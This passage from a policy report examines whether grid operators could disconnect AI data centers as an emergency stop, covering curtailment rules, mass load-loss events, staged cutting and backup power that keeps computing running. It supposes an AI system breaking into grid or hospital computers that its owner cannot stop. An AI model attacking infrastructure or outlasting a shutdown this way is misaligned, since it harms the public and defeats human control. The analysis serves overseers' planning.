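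SPP's trigger for cutting conditional customers is broader than the one in section 39.170(a), because SPP can cut them when a single line is close to its limit, even if it has plenty of generation. Conditional customers also rank below existing customers and everyone with firm service, so they should lose supply first. The closest equivalent in Texas is the provisional controllable load in Batch Zero, which also gets an early connection in exchange for accepting cuts when the lines are full.

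Neither Utility Dive nor Certrec mentions a minimum notice period. SPP instructs utilities rather than operating customers' switches, so the data center would probably reduce its own load first, with the utility's breaker as the fallback. SPP warns that these customers face curtailment and, in extreme circumstances, loss of power. DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes a federal emergency order that allowed SPP to use backup generation as a last resort, and SPP may have done so.

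SPP's power to cut customers on conditional service first is temporary. Conditional service ends after seven years at most, and once a data center gets firm service, it has the same standing as other firm customers. The sites most exposed to a cut in SPP's territory will therefore be the newest ones, and they will have a strong incentive to get firm service.

FERC approved this arrangement four months before it rejected PJM's. The outcomes probably differed because an SPP customer asks for a lesser grade of transmission service, which FERC regulates, while PJM wanted to impose cuts on retail customers through their utilities. PJM's cuts weren't entirely involuntary, since a data center could have avoided them by bringing new capacity. Still, the two decisions suggest that a federal curtailment rule is safest legally when the customer has agreed to it.

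### The federal proceeding

The Energy Department had wanted a national approach. On October 23, 2025, it sent FERC a letter and a proposed rulemaking under a law that lets the energy secretary put proposals before the commission. According to White & Case, the department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over connecting large loads to the transmission network. Enchanted Rock, which sells on-site generation, says in *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand* that one of the proposal's principles offered a 60-day study to customers that agreed to be curtailable or to run their own generators when told to.

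FERC responded on June 18, 2026 with "show cause" orders, which require a grid operator either to defend its existing rules or to propose better ones. It did not adopt a national rule. FERC's *Summaries June 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026) lists six orders, including those to PJM, SPP and the operators in California and the Midwest. In the order to PJM, FERC (2026) cited concerns that large loads were not joining the transmission system efficiently. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, wrote that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the grid operators on a "short leash".

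The orders do not cover regions without a regional grid operator, which include much of the Southeast and the West. Utilities there run their own networks under state regulation. FERC kept the Energy Department's docket open in case it decides to act on those regions later.

The major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed studying new loads and new generators together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible loads, customers that bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer. FERC still has to rule on the proposals. More than a year after the department's letter, the proceeding had produced no federal rule on when a grid operator may cut off a data center.

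### Ireland

Ireland has focused on making data centers supply their own power. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office.

In November 2021 the Irish energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the grid companies how to judge applications from data centers. The criteria included whether the site could provide dispatchable generation or storage at least equal to its demand, and whether it could reduce its consumption at the grid operator's request when the system was constrained. The criteria set no standard notice period and applied to applicants rather than to data centers already running.

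In its December 2025 connection policy, Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, made it a firm requirement for large new data centers to provide generation or storage that matches their demand, on site or nearby. This capacity must take part in the wholesale market. When supply is short, the grid operator can then use the data center's generators to relieve the shortage without interrupting its computing.

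On-site generators of this size would make an emergency stop harder, as the gas turbines planned at Goodnight would. But power from a plant a few miles away may have to cross the public network to reach the data center, where a breaker could still interrupt it.

### The rules compared

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who orders the cut | Trigger | Notice | Who makes the cut | Sites covered |
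|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Texas, section 39.170(a):** law in force, detailed rules unfinished | ERCOT | Firm load shed | No minimum | The utility or the customer | High-voltage customers that connect after 2025, with two exemptions |
| **PJM, manual load dump:** in force | PJM | Last stage of a shortage | Possibly very little | The utility | Old and new |
| **PJM, Interim Resource Adequacy Service:** FERC rejected it | PJM | Tight reserves, before paid emergency cuts | A warning to utilities, then an instruction | The customer, at its utility's direction | New sites of 50 MW or more without enough new capacity |
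| **PJM, interim service beside power plants:** FERC approved it, with some terms under revision in June | PJM | Tight supply ahead of an emergency | No minimum reported | Probably the customer first | Sites that choose it |
| **SPP, conditional service:** FERC approved it in June | SPP | Constrained lines or an emergency | No minimum reported | Probably the customer first, then the utility | New large sites that choose it, for up to seven years |
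| **Ireland, CRU criteria and policy:** adopted in 2021 and 2025 | The grid operator | System constraint | No standard period in the 2021 criteria | The customer | New applicants |

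## What happens when many data centers drop off the grid at once

Large groups of data centers have already disconnected from the grid at once without being ordered to. In Northern Virginia, data centers drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected in July 2024, and data centers drawing about 3,800 MW did so in July 2026. Both times, the sites' own protection systems reacted to a fault on a single power line. The grid kept running, and the two events are the best evidence so far of what would happen if an operator deliberately cut off many data centers.

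### Northern Virginia, July 2024

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, reconstructs the first event to the millisecond. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor (a device that protects a line from voltage surges) failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Breakers disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, as intended.

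Many short circuits are brief, so breakers usually close again automatically to check whether the short circuit has cleared. This line's controls made three attempts from each end, mostly at different times. The damage was permanent, so every attempt fed the short circuit again, resulting in six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault cut nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds.

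Data centers have batteries that take over at once when voltage sags. After a single dip, most battery systems return the load to the grid almost immediately. But many of these sites also counted the dips. Typically, three within a minute switched a site to backup power, where it stayed until someone switched it back by hand. About 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first.

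The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it data centers. ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements* describes 25 to 30 separate loads, none above 85 MW. The utility's equipment disconnected none of them. A counter that disconnects a building after repeated dips is a sensible precaution for one building, since repeated dips may mean that worse is coming. But dozens of buildings had similar settings and experienced the same dips, so they disconnected together.

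Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to 60. Voltage rose to 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, equipment that raises voltage when lines are heavily loaded. Most of the load stayed off the grid for hours. Its return caused no significant problems, but NERC warned that a large load reconnecting without coordination could cause problems in future.

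### The larger event of July 2026

A similar event took about 1,500 MW off the same utility's network in February 2025. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, part of a 230 kV line came loose from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Again, the breakers worked properly and the data centers dropped off the grid.

This time, load dropped off in two waves. According to PJM, the first removed 2,970 MW. That loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to drop off. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes a preliminary timeline from the utility, Dominion Energy, that puts the second wave about a minute after the first. PJM gives the overall loss as about 3,800 MW, less than the two waves combined, perhaps because some sites had begun to return. Demand across Dominion's zone fell by 22%.

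Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM's operators reduced power plant output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The customers returned to the grid within half an hour, much sooner than in 2024.

The second wave is more worrying because the first disconnections caused it. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. Wind and solar farms once had much the same problem, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

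In December 2022, about 1,600 MW dropped off the Texas grid near Odessa, and frequency reached 60.235 Hz, according to ESIG. The 2026 Virginia loss was more than twice as large but moved frequency less than half as far, because Virginia belongs to a much bigger grid that covers most of eastern North America.

Data centers were only part of the Odessa event. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) explains that a breaker failed and a second short circuit lasted a third of a second, several times longer than normal, so around 180 loads of all kinds cut back. Up to mid-2025, the most electronic load ERCOT had seen drop off in one event was 432 MW. But ERCOT calculated that a severe fault at the wrong spot in West Texas could remove 1,500 to 2,500 MW if the computing sites there were running at their approved maximum.

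### Why losing demand is dangerous

When many data centers drop off the grid at once, the sudden loss of demand leaves a surplus of power, which pushes the grid's frequency up. Power plants have protective relays that disconnect them when the frequency is too high or too low, so if it rises far enough, some plants will disconnect. If too many do, the surplus turns into a shortage, and the grid can end up cutting off power to homes.

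High voltage is a more local danger. It can damage equipment, and as Virginia found, it can make other customers disconnect.

The lines can overload too. Suppose a region produces 5,000 MW, uses 2,000 MW and exports the other 3,000 MW over lines that can safely carry 3,500 MW. If 1,000 MW of local demand vanishes, the exports jump to 4,000 MW. ESIG reports that ERCOT has lowered some of its limits on flows between regions to leave room for such a jump, which means limiting power plants' output before anything has gone wrong.

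### How fast frequency rises

In the first moments, the rate depends on how much energy the grid's spinning machines already hold:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2E)

Here df/dt is the initial rate of change in hertz per second, f0 is normal frequency, ΔP is the lost load, and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. The 2 is there because a machine's energy grows with the square of its speed, so raising frequency by 1% takes about 2% more energy.

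For a loss of 2.6 GW when the machines hold 150 gigawatt-seconds:

60 × 2.6 / (2 × 150) = 0.52 Hz per second

At that rate, frequency would pass 60.5 Hz within a second. The loss of a 660 MW power source in November 2026, described earlier, changed the frequency by only 0.042 Hz in total.

The inertia figure of 150 gigawatt-seconds is somewhat cautious, since ERCOT's *Status Update Evaluation of Voltage Ride Through Requirement* (2026) tested a base case of about 201 and a low case of about 174. The table gives the initial rate of frequency change for each, in hertz per second.

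| Load lost at once | E = 150 | E = 174 | E = 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 MW | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2,600 MW | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 3,200 MW | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 MW | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.49 |

The rise in frequency soon slows. Motors across the grid speed up slightly and use more power. Within seconds, many power plants automatically reduce their output in proportion to the rise, and batteries can reduce theirs or start charging. Over the following minutes, operators send the plants lower targets, and frequency returns to 60 Hz.

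Texas RE, which monitors compliance with reliability standards on ERCOT's grid, gives the minimum automatic response as 412 MW for each 0.1 Hz of frequency change. That standard covers lost generation, but if the response to lost load were equally strong, losing 2,600 MW of load would leave frequency about 0.63 Hz too high until operators stepped in. The real response is probably stronger. The Odessa figures imply about 680 MW per 0.1 Hz, which would make the rise about 0.38 Hz.

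That holds only while the plants can still reduce their output. Late on a mild night, many conventional plants are already running near their minimum, and a plant at its minimum can go lower only by shutting off.

### How much load ERCOT can afford to lose

ERCOT has two limits, one for the design of a single connection and one for the whole grid.

The first is the 1,000 MW cap on how much load a new site may lose in a single failure, such as the loss of one line or of two lines on the same towers. It applies to projects that submitted their connection studies on or after June 1, 2025. ERCOT gave frequency stability as the reason. When members of an ERCOT subcommittee questioned the number, ERCOT said it came from an existing study and offered to revisit it after newer studies.

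The second limit is 3,200 MW, the most load that ERCOT believes it can lose at once before frequency may become unstable. The limit was 2,600 MW in 2025, according to ERCOT's *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (2025). ERCOT's original analysis used grid conditions from 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, the most limiting case it had found, when the plants and batteries running had unusually little room to reduce output. ERCOT also assumed that the lost load would not come back. It later said it would add more recent conditions, with newer plants and batteries, which probably explains the higher limit.

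The limit is therefore cautious and assumes a night with poor grid conditions. Ricardo de Azevedo of ON.energy, which sells backup power systems, told E&E News that losing 2.6 GW at once in West Texas "can take down the whole region". That figure matches ERCOT's older threshold, but ERCOT now thinks the grid could withstand such a loss.

The load lost when a group of data centers disconnects could soon exceed even the higher limit. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identifies four groups of large loads that could each drop more than 3,200 MW after one disturbance if every site ran at its full approved level. Two are in West Texas and two are in north and north-central Texas (Cheng and Huang, *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update*, 2026). As of June 2026, none of the groups was drawing that much power.

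Sites that can survive a voltage dip still count toward the limit if the fault is on their own line. Under a preliminary method in ERCOT's *Final Interim LL VRT assessment update* (2026), if a fault would directly disconnect a 600 MW site of this kind, nearby sites that can't survive the dip may total at most 2,600 MW.

If a group's demand approaches the limit, ERCOT may cap it in real time. ERCOT could then curtail data centers even when power is plentiful, just because too many of them might disconnect at once. New large loads must also pass a quarterly stability study before they connect, and ERCOT can make the connection conditional on such a cap.

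*PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) reports that transmission upgrades would not fix the problem for most of the faults ERCOT tested, and that a new reserve service to lower frequency quickly would not be effective either. ERCOT has proposed writing the 3,200 MW limit into its planning rules. Under the proposal, ERCOT could allocate less power to new sites if no transmission project costing less than $200 million solved the problem. The proposal was still in committee in June.

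### The dips that a Texas data center must survive

The more direct remedy is to stop data centers from leaving over brief disturbances. On July 9, 2026 the PUCT voted 5–0 for ride-through rules that took effect on August 1. They set a minimum time for which a large computing site must stay connected at each voltage, measured where the utility hands over the power:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
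|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | No time limit |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A site may draw less power during a deep voltage dip, but it must generally return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It must also stay connected indefinitely at frequencies between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for nearly five minutes at frequencies somewhat outside that range.

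The rules also ban the counters that caused most of the 2024 loss. A site that can survive each dip may not disconnect just because of how many occur. Where equipment makes a counter unavoidable, the counter must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The Virginia line produced six dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than 0.07 seconds, so sites that met the Texas rules should have stayed connected.

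A repeat of the second wave of disconnections in 2026 is harder to rule out. Until January 2028, a site may still disconnect if voltage stays above 108% of normal for five seconds and its equipment needs the protection.

After a failure, the owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and normally 180 more to carry it out, so a site could remain vulnerable for about a year. ERCOT can order the site off the grid sooner if it poses an imminent risk.

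Most of the computing sites now running in Texas are exempt from the rules. The exemption covers any site that was drawing power, or had ERCOT's approval to do so, by November 14, 2025. It also covers some planned sites that had signed agreements, funding and, in most cases, an approved study by that date. A site loses its exemption if it later makes a change big enough to need a new connection study. ERCOT will have to manage the older sites by capping their demand.

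### The industry's objections

One complaint was the cost of complying, which Jessi Goostree of the Texas Blockchain Council puts at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). That would be $150–300 million for a 300 MW site. She said ERCOT could have studied whether planned transmission lines, new power plants and new market services would help instead. ERCOT's results on transmission weaken her argument about alternatives, but her cost estimate may still be right for some miners, who earn less per megawatt than AI companies and have had less reason to buy batteries.

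The Data Center Coalition, which Google supported in its comments, opposed a rapid rollout and asked for an engineering process to consider other solutions first (Poursoltan, 2026, *NOGRR Comments*). The coalition also tried to move the exemption date, first to January 2027 and later to June 2026, but ERCOT kept it at November 2025.

The coalition also thought the rules singled out data centers and cryptocurrency mines, as ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) from March acknowledge. ERCOT has a fairly strong case for treating them differently. It has seen electronic loads drop off the grid during ordinary faults that breakers clear in about a tenth of a second, while other large loads typically stay connected. It also plans separate rules for other large loads.

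The legal objection may matter most in the long run. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large power users, argued that ERCOT has no authority to impose standards on retail customers, and wanted the word "requirements" changed to "guidance". In April, ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) cited its statutory duty to keep the network reliable, which ERCOT had already used to justify rules for wind and solar plants. A PUCT staff member compared the rules to standards for home wiring, which affect homeowners without regulating them. The consumers' group told E&E News that it would plan to sue if ERCOT imposed similar requirements on the group's members.

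### Federal standards

NERC's mandatory standards apply nationwide, including in Texas, but they do not yet bind data centers. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* lists two NERC white papers and a guideline on these risks, none of which is mandatory. On July 16, 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file by the end of the year a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads.

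Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. NERC's summer draft would require owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or more, to register with NERC. The first standards were to cover connection requirements and the data engineers need to model each site. NERC expects to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027.

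### Cutting several gigawatts on purpose

The Texas ride-through rules govern how a data center reacts to a disturbance on the grid, so they do not protect it from an ordered disconnection. If voltage and frequency are normal and the utility opens the breaker on a valid order, the site has not failed to meet the ride-through requirements. The frequency rules also exempt sites that drop off as part of a utility's under-frequency relay scheme or a reserve service they have sold.

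Physical limits constrain disconnection more than these rules do. Disconnecting a single 300 MW site would not be a problem, since the grid regularly absorbs larger shocks. Cutting 10,000 MW at once would be reckless. If grid frequency rose by 2 Hz per second, it would pass 61.2 Hz in about 0.6 seconds, before most power plants could respond.

ERCOT cut 20,000 MW of demand in February 2021 after power plants had failed, so the cuts brought demand back in line with supply. But an AI emergency stop would probably start from a balanced grid, where every megawatt of demand cut would leave a megawatt of surplus generation.

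Operators would therefore have to turn power plants down as they cut the load. A cautious plan would remove no more than about 1,000 MW at a time, well below the 3,200 MW limit, and let frequency settle before the next step. Recovery took about four minutes after the 2024 Virginia event and nine after the larger one. With pauses of that length, a rough estimate for ten steps is 35 to 80 minutes, though Texas might need longer because its grid is smaller than Virginia's. ERCOT could go faster if it had already lowered plants' output, or if it disconnected a data center and a power plant of similar size at the same moment.

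Each step should be small enough that the grid can also handle data centers that disconnect on their own. If 1,000 MW of ordered cuts raised local voltage and caused another 1,000 MW to disconnect, the grid would have to absorb a 2,000 MW loss of demand. Operators could reduce that risk by spreading each step across several regions and switching off nearby capacitor banks. They would also need to check that the power no longer used locally did not overload the lines carrying it out of the area.

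Owners could smooth the reduction by lowering their demand gradually. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) reports that one utility, Southern Company, limits large loads to changes of 20 MW a minute in normal operation. At that pace a 1,000 MW campus would take 50 minutes to reach zero, though many sites could ramp down at the same time. If an owner refused to cooperate, operators could only open the breakers, which would cut demand in abrupt steps.

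The data centers would also have to reconnect in stages, because a sudden return of their load causes a power shortage. Zahedi and colleagues report that Dominion requires a staged reconnection plan from large customers, and that California's PG&E requires them to get permission from its control center before reconnecting.

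## Why a data center can keep running after the grid is cut off

Most data centers have batteries and generators because grid power sometimes fails. This equipment works the same way whether a lightning strike or an operator's order opened the breaker. In July 2024, it took over at dozens of data center buildings in Northern Virginia without an operator's order.

### From batteries to generators

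The first layer of protection is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics between the building's switchgear and the servers. It can carry the servers only briefly, while diesel generators outside start up. Times vary from site to site, but a typical sequence looks like this:

| Time after the breaker opens | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The batteries take over, with no gap that the servers would notice |
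| A few seconds | The controls rule out a brief dip and signal the generators to start |
| 10–15 seconds | The engines reach full speed |
| Up to a minute or two | Transfer switches move the load to the generators in stages |
| 5–15 minutes | The batteries would run out if no generator had started |
| 1–2 days | The fuel tanks run dry unless trucks refill them |

A transfer switch connects the building to either the utility or the generators. This keeps the generators from feeding power back into lines that utility workers believe are dead.

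The riskiest part is the minute or so before the generators take the load. An engine may fail to start, or an old battery may run out early, so large sites usually install spare units. At many sites the big chillers also have no power until the generators take over, and without cooling a hall full of AI servers can overheat within minutes.

If a data center is warned before the grid is cut off, its staff can start the generators beforehand and barely use the batteries. PJM (2026) expects large loads to be ready to run on backup generation within 15 minutes of its instruction. Most of that time is for people to pass on messages and prepare, since the equipment can switch much faster.

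Fuel limits how long a data center can run on diesel generators. A large generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 300 MW site would use about 21,000 gallons an hour, or half a million gallons a day. At 8,000 gallons per tanker truck, it would need more than 60 deliveries a day to keep running once its tanks were empty. This would seriously constrain a site trying to run for a week, but power shortages usually end sooner.

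### AI halls without backup

Some AI data centers leave out most of this equipment. Microsoft says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that its Fairwater site in Atlanta can do without on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for its GPUs, the chips that do the AI computing. The company chose a location with very reliable grid power instead, which saved money and let the site open sooner.

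Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99% availability (about 53 minutes of downtime a year) at the cost normally associated with 99.9% (about 8.8 hours).

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, which uses satellite images, permits and public disclosures, estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 321 MW and has the computing capacity of about 374,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If the utility disconnected the site, its GPUs would probably stop within seconds. For the GPUs at a site like this, disconnection is nearly the same as shutdown. Microsoft's statement doesn't cover the storage and network equipment, which may have its own backup power.

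Training needs backup power less than cloud services do, because a training run that loses power can restart from its last saved copy, while an outage at a cloud data center immediately interrupts banks, shops and other customers. Running a finished model for paying users is more like a cloud service, so its owner has more reason to pay for backup. Cutting the grid supply would therefore probably be less likely to stop an AI system already serving customers than one still in training.

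Microsoft's design also casts some doubt on Crusoe's warning in the Goodnight case that a fast stop could damage its servers. Microsoft is unlikely to have left out the UPS if it expected a rare loss of power to wreck billions of dollars' worth of chips. But the two companies' equipment may differ, and Microsoft may have judged that the damage would cost less than the backup.

One site isn't enough to show how common such halls are. Someone planning an emergency stop would need to know which halls at a given site have backup power, and the Texas law of 2025 helps collect that information.

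### "Deploy" or "curtail"

Section 37.0561(e) of the Texas law allows ERCOT to direct a utility to require a large customer to "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load". ERCOT may do this once it has used all the services it can buy on the market, except those that respond to frequency.

The law defines on-site backup as generation that cannot export power to ERCOT's grid and can serve at least half of the site's demand. It doesn't specify how many megawatts the customer must give up. The table shows how the rule could work for a site that normally draws 300 MW.

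| Backup on site | What the site does | Draw from the grid | Computing still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | Runs all its generators | 0 MW | All |
| 150 MW | Runs all its generators | 150 MW | All |
| 150 MW | Runs its generators and sheds the rest | 0 MW | About half |
| 300 MW | Leaves the generators off and curtails fully | 0 MW | None |
| 100 MW | Nothing, because its backup falls below the threshold | 300 MW | All |

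The first two responses clearly count as deploying the backup. Both leave every computer running, which is not a problem in a power shortage. If the customer ignored the instruction and the utility opened the breaker, the site's controls would start the generators anyway.

The last row shows that a site with too little backup to meet the definition can't receive this instruction, even though it would have to stop computing without the grid. A utility could still cut it off during firm load shed. The rule therefore covers only the sites best able to keep computing without grid power.

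ERCOT must also set a threshold at which it may give customers "reasonable notice" that such an instruction could follow. The act lets ERCOT set this threshold before any energy emergency alert, although the University of Texas' *Senate Bill 6*, a plain-language guide to the act, describes it as a trigger during a grid emergency. When calculating prices, ERCOT must count the megawatts it gains from these instructions as firm load shed.

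Cities and cooperatives that run their own utilities can set stricter standards than the state's. The university's guide gives the example of an 80 MW data center whose municipal utility imposes tighter curtailment rules. Such a utility could perhaps also ask for a way to turn off the data center's generators, although the guide doesn't suggest this.

### What ERCOT will know about the generators

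The same subsection requires the PUCT's connection standards to make large customers disclose their backup generation to the utility, which must pass the information to ERCOT. The PUCT adopted those standards in September 2026. In July, ERCOT had not started setting up its process for receiving and keeping the information.

This disclosure may be more useful for an emergency stop than the power to order generators on. ERCOT's operators need to know how many megawatts of load a site can take off the grid. Someone trying to stop the computers would also want to know how much fuel is on hand, which halls the generators supply and whether they start automatically. The act requires only "information about" the backup facilities, so the detail depends on the rules the PUCT and ERCOT write.

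### Air permits

Diesel exhaust is harmful, so air permits commonly restrict how long backup generators may run, especially while grid power is still available. Section 37.0561(e) does not authorize or require anyone to break an emissions limit. A site that couldn't legally run its generators would have to cut its power use instead, and some of its computers would stop.

Senate Bill 2321, another Texas law of 2025, makes that less likely. According to ERCOT's summary, the grid operator can notify the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) that it needs more generation to deal with an emergency or a significant risk of one. The TCEQ may then choose not to enforce emissions limits on power plants and on-site backup generators for as long as ERCOT requests. ERCOT finished its procedures for this in January 2026.

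The relief makes sense in a blackout, when a day of diesel fumes may be better than leaving homes without heat. But it also removes one of the few legal reasons a disconnected data center might have to stop computing.

State discretion doesn't lift federal limits. During the January 2026 winter storm, ERCOT obtained relief from the TCEQ and the federal government at the same time.

### The winter-storm orders of January 2026

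On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the country's grid operators to be ready to use backup generation at data centers and other large sites. His department estimated that more than 35 GW of backup generation was unused nationwide, the American Public Power Association reported.

ERCOT applied for an emergency order two days later. It expected demand of about 84,000 MW on the Monday morning, above its winter record of 80,560 MW. Its *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) sought authority to make customers use their backup generators "instead of grid power" before any firm load shed. Wright granted the request the same day and amended the order on January 25.

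ERCOT's request used almost the same trigger as section 37.0561(e), which is that all market services have been used up except those that respond to frequency. For about three days, the federal order gave ERCOT a version of a power that Texas had enacted but not yet put into practice. The order also covered older sites, which the Texas provision covers only if they expand.

ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026) explains how an instruction would have worked:

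1. The Energy Department identified data centers to ERCOT, which notified them that the order applied. Other customers with at least 1 MW of backup could opt in.
2. If conditions became bad enough, ERCOT would email each customer and tell it to move to backup generation.
3. The customer had to switch "promptly". A generator without approval to run in parallel with the grid could serve only load that the customer had first disconnected.
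4. When ERCOT lifted the instruction, the customer had a reasonable period to wind its generators down.

ERCOT would have sent the email only to the customer. Under the notice, the utility did not have to act even if the customer failed to comply. For a few days, ERCOT had the direct contact with data centers that the PUCT's chairman requested in July, but it had no way to force a disconnection unless the shortage reached firm load shed.

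The order excluded generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals, 911 call centers and water plants. Customers in Emergency Response Service could not take part either, presumably because ERCOT was already counting on their generators.

ERCOT almost certainly never sent the instruction. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that the operator issued no energy emergency alert and did not ask people to conserve power. Cloud cover kept parts of Texas warmer than expected, and closed schools and businesses used less power.

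PJM received a similar order on January 26. It planned to have transmission utilities contact the local companies that serve data centers. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) says messages would go through each customer's usual account representative. In a capacity shortage, PJM would warn of involuntary cuts only after the utilities confirmed that they had tried to reach the data centers. PJM later said it had not needed to use the order, according to Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026).

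The clearest use came in Florida, where more than 100 local entities ran about 300 MW of backup generation on February 2, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026). It mentions hundreds of Publix grocery stores but no data centers. The department called its five backup orders "the largest demand response program in American history". That could be true only of the capacity they made available, because PJM's ordinary demand response program delivered about 20 times the Florida amount on a single day that July.

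Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, reported that the orders put grid reliability ahead of air pollution rules and could expose communities near the generators to dangerous emissions.

In September, a joint review by FERC, NERC and its regional organizations partly credited the department's emergency orders for the grid's performance that winter. But those orders also allowed ordinary power plants to exceed their permits, so the review is weak evidence that backup power at data centers helped.

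### A near miss in July

PJM made what it improvised in January a standing procedure, Attachment O of its emergency manual. The procedure takes effect only if PJM requests and receives a federal emergency order (Dajewski, 2026, *Manual 13, Emergency Operations Revision 98*).

Under the procedure, PJM first uses all available power plants and demand response. It then tells the affected utilities how many megawatts of large load may have to switch to backup power. If conditions worsen, it issues a second message that starts the switch. PJM calls on sites in the zone that is short of power before calling on sites elsewhere.

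Utilities could move data centers to backup power by asking them to switch, or by cutting their grid supply so that the backup starts automatically. An early June draft from PJM (2026) described the second method, in which utilities would disconnect large loads "from utility source power". The June 24 edition says the load is to be "directed to operate on back-up generation".

E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* reported that PJM had already obtained another order in May, when an early heat wave arrived while many plants were down for maintenance. The procedure came closest to use on July 2, 2026. PJM's demand reached a preliminary record of 168,158 MW, and unplanned outages took out 18,100 MW of generation. Demand response supplied about 6,113 MW of relief. That evening PJM issued the first warning for the areas around Baltimore and Washington and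 for Dominion's territory, according to Hanson (2026) in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, but it never issued the second message.

Later that month, the grid in Virginia accidentally lost data center load. This gives better evidence than any of the federal orders did that data centers can leave the grid together and run on their own power.

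The orders are becoming routine. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that the Energy Department issued another for PJM on July 14, and that in October it authorized a power distributor to direct large customers to switch to backup power if needed. Each new order gives data centers another reason to keep their generators ready, and probably makes a grid disconnection less likely to stop their computers.

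### Campuses with their own power plants

Some AI developers now build gas plants to run their computers every day, often because they can't get enough grid power soon enough. In July 2025, the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, permitted the AI company xAI to run 15 gas turbines, totaling 247 MW, at its Memphis data center. Crusoe plans almost four times that capacity for the Goodnight campus, with 933 MW of turbines separate from the grid.

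These gas plants avoid the main weakness of diesel backup, its dependence on fuel trucks, because a pipeline supplies them continuously. But most keep little or no fuel on site, so they stop soon after the gas supply does. A campus with no grid connection also needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

What a grid operator can order depends on how the plant connects:

- **No connection to the grid.** The operator has no supply to cut and no output to call on.
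- **A grid connection, but a plant that can't export.** The operator can curtail whatever the site still draws from the grid. In Texas, a plant like this can meet the legal definition of backup generation if it can serve half the site's demand. But if it is already running at full output, an order to deploy it changes nothing.
- **A plant that can export.** The operator can generally call on the plant during a shortage, and may be able to have the data center curtailed so that more of the plant's output reaches the grid. Disconnecting the whole site may leave the plant supplying the computers, if its controls can keep it stable without the grid.

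Only the third arrangement gives a grid operator much influence over a plant that is already running, and in a shortage the operator will want that plant to produce as much as it can. To stop the computers, someone would have to open the breaker between the plant and the data center, or shut down the plant. ERCOT requires a separate breaker for the load, but that rule doesn't let it cut power to a campus that has never connected to the grid.

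## Legal authority to cut power for a reason other than a power shortage

No Texas or federal electricity law clearly lets anyone cut power to a data center because of what its computers are doing. The legal basis is stronger if an AI system attacks the grid itself, since several emergency powers exist to protect the grid.

The table gives a rough judgment of how far each legal power would extend to two cases. In the first, an AI system in a Texas data center is breaking into the control systems of power plants and utilities, and its owner can't or won't stop it. In the second, the system is breaking into hospitals' computers instead, while the grid runs normally and has power to spare.

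| Authority | Who can use it | Whom it reaches | AI attacking the grid | AI attacking hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas curtailment provisions | ERCOT | Utility or customer | Absent, unless the attack causes a shortage | Absent |
| ERCOT's reliability instructions | ERCOT's operators | Utility or QSE | Fairly clear | Absent |
| Rules on dangerous conditions | The utility | Customer | Arguable | Weak |
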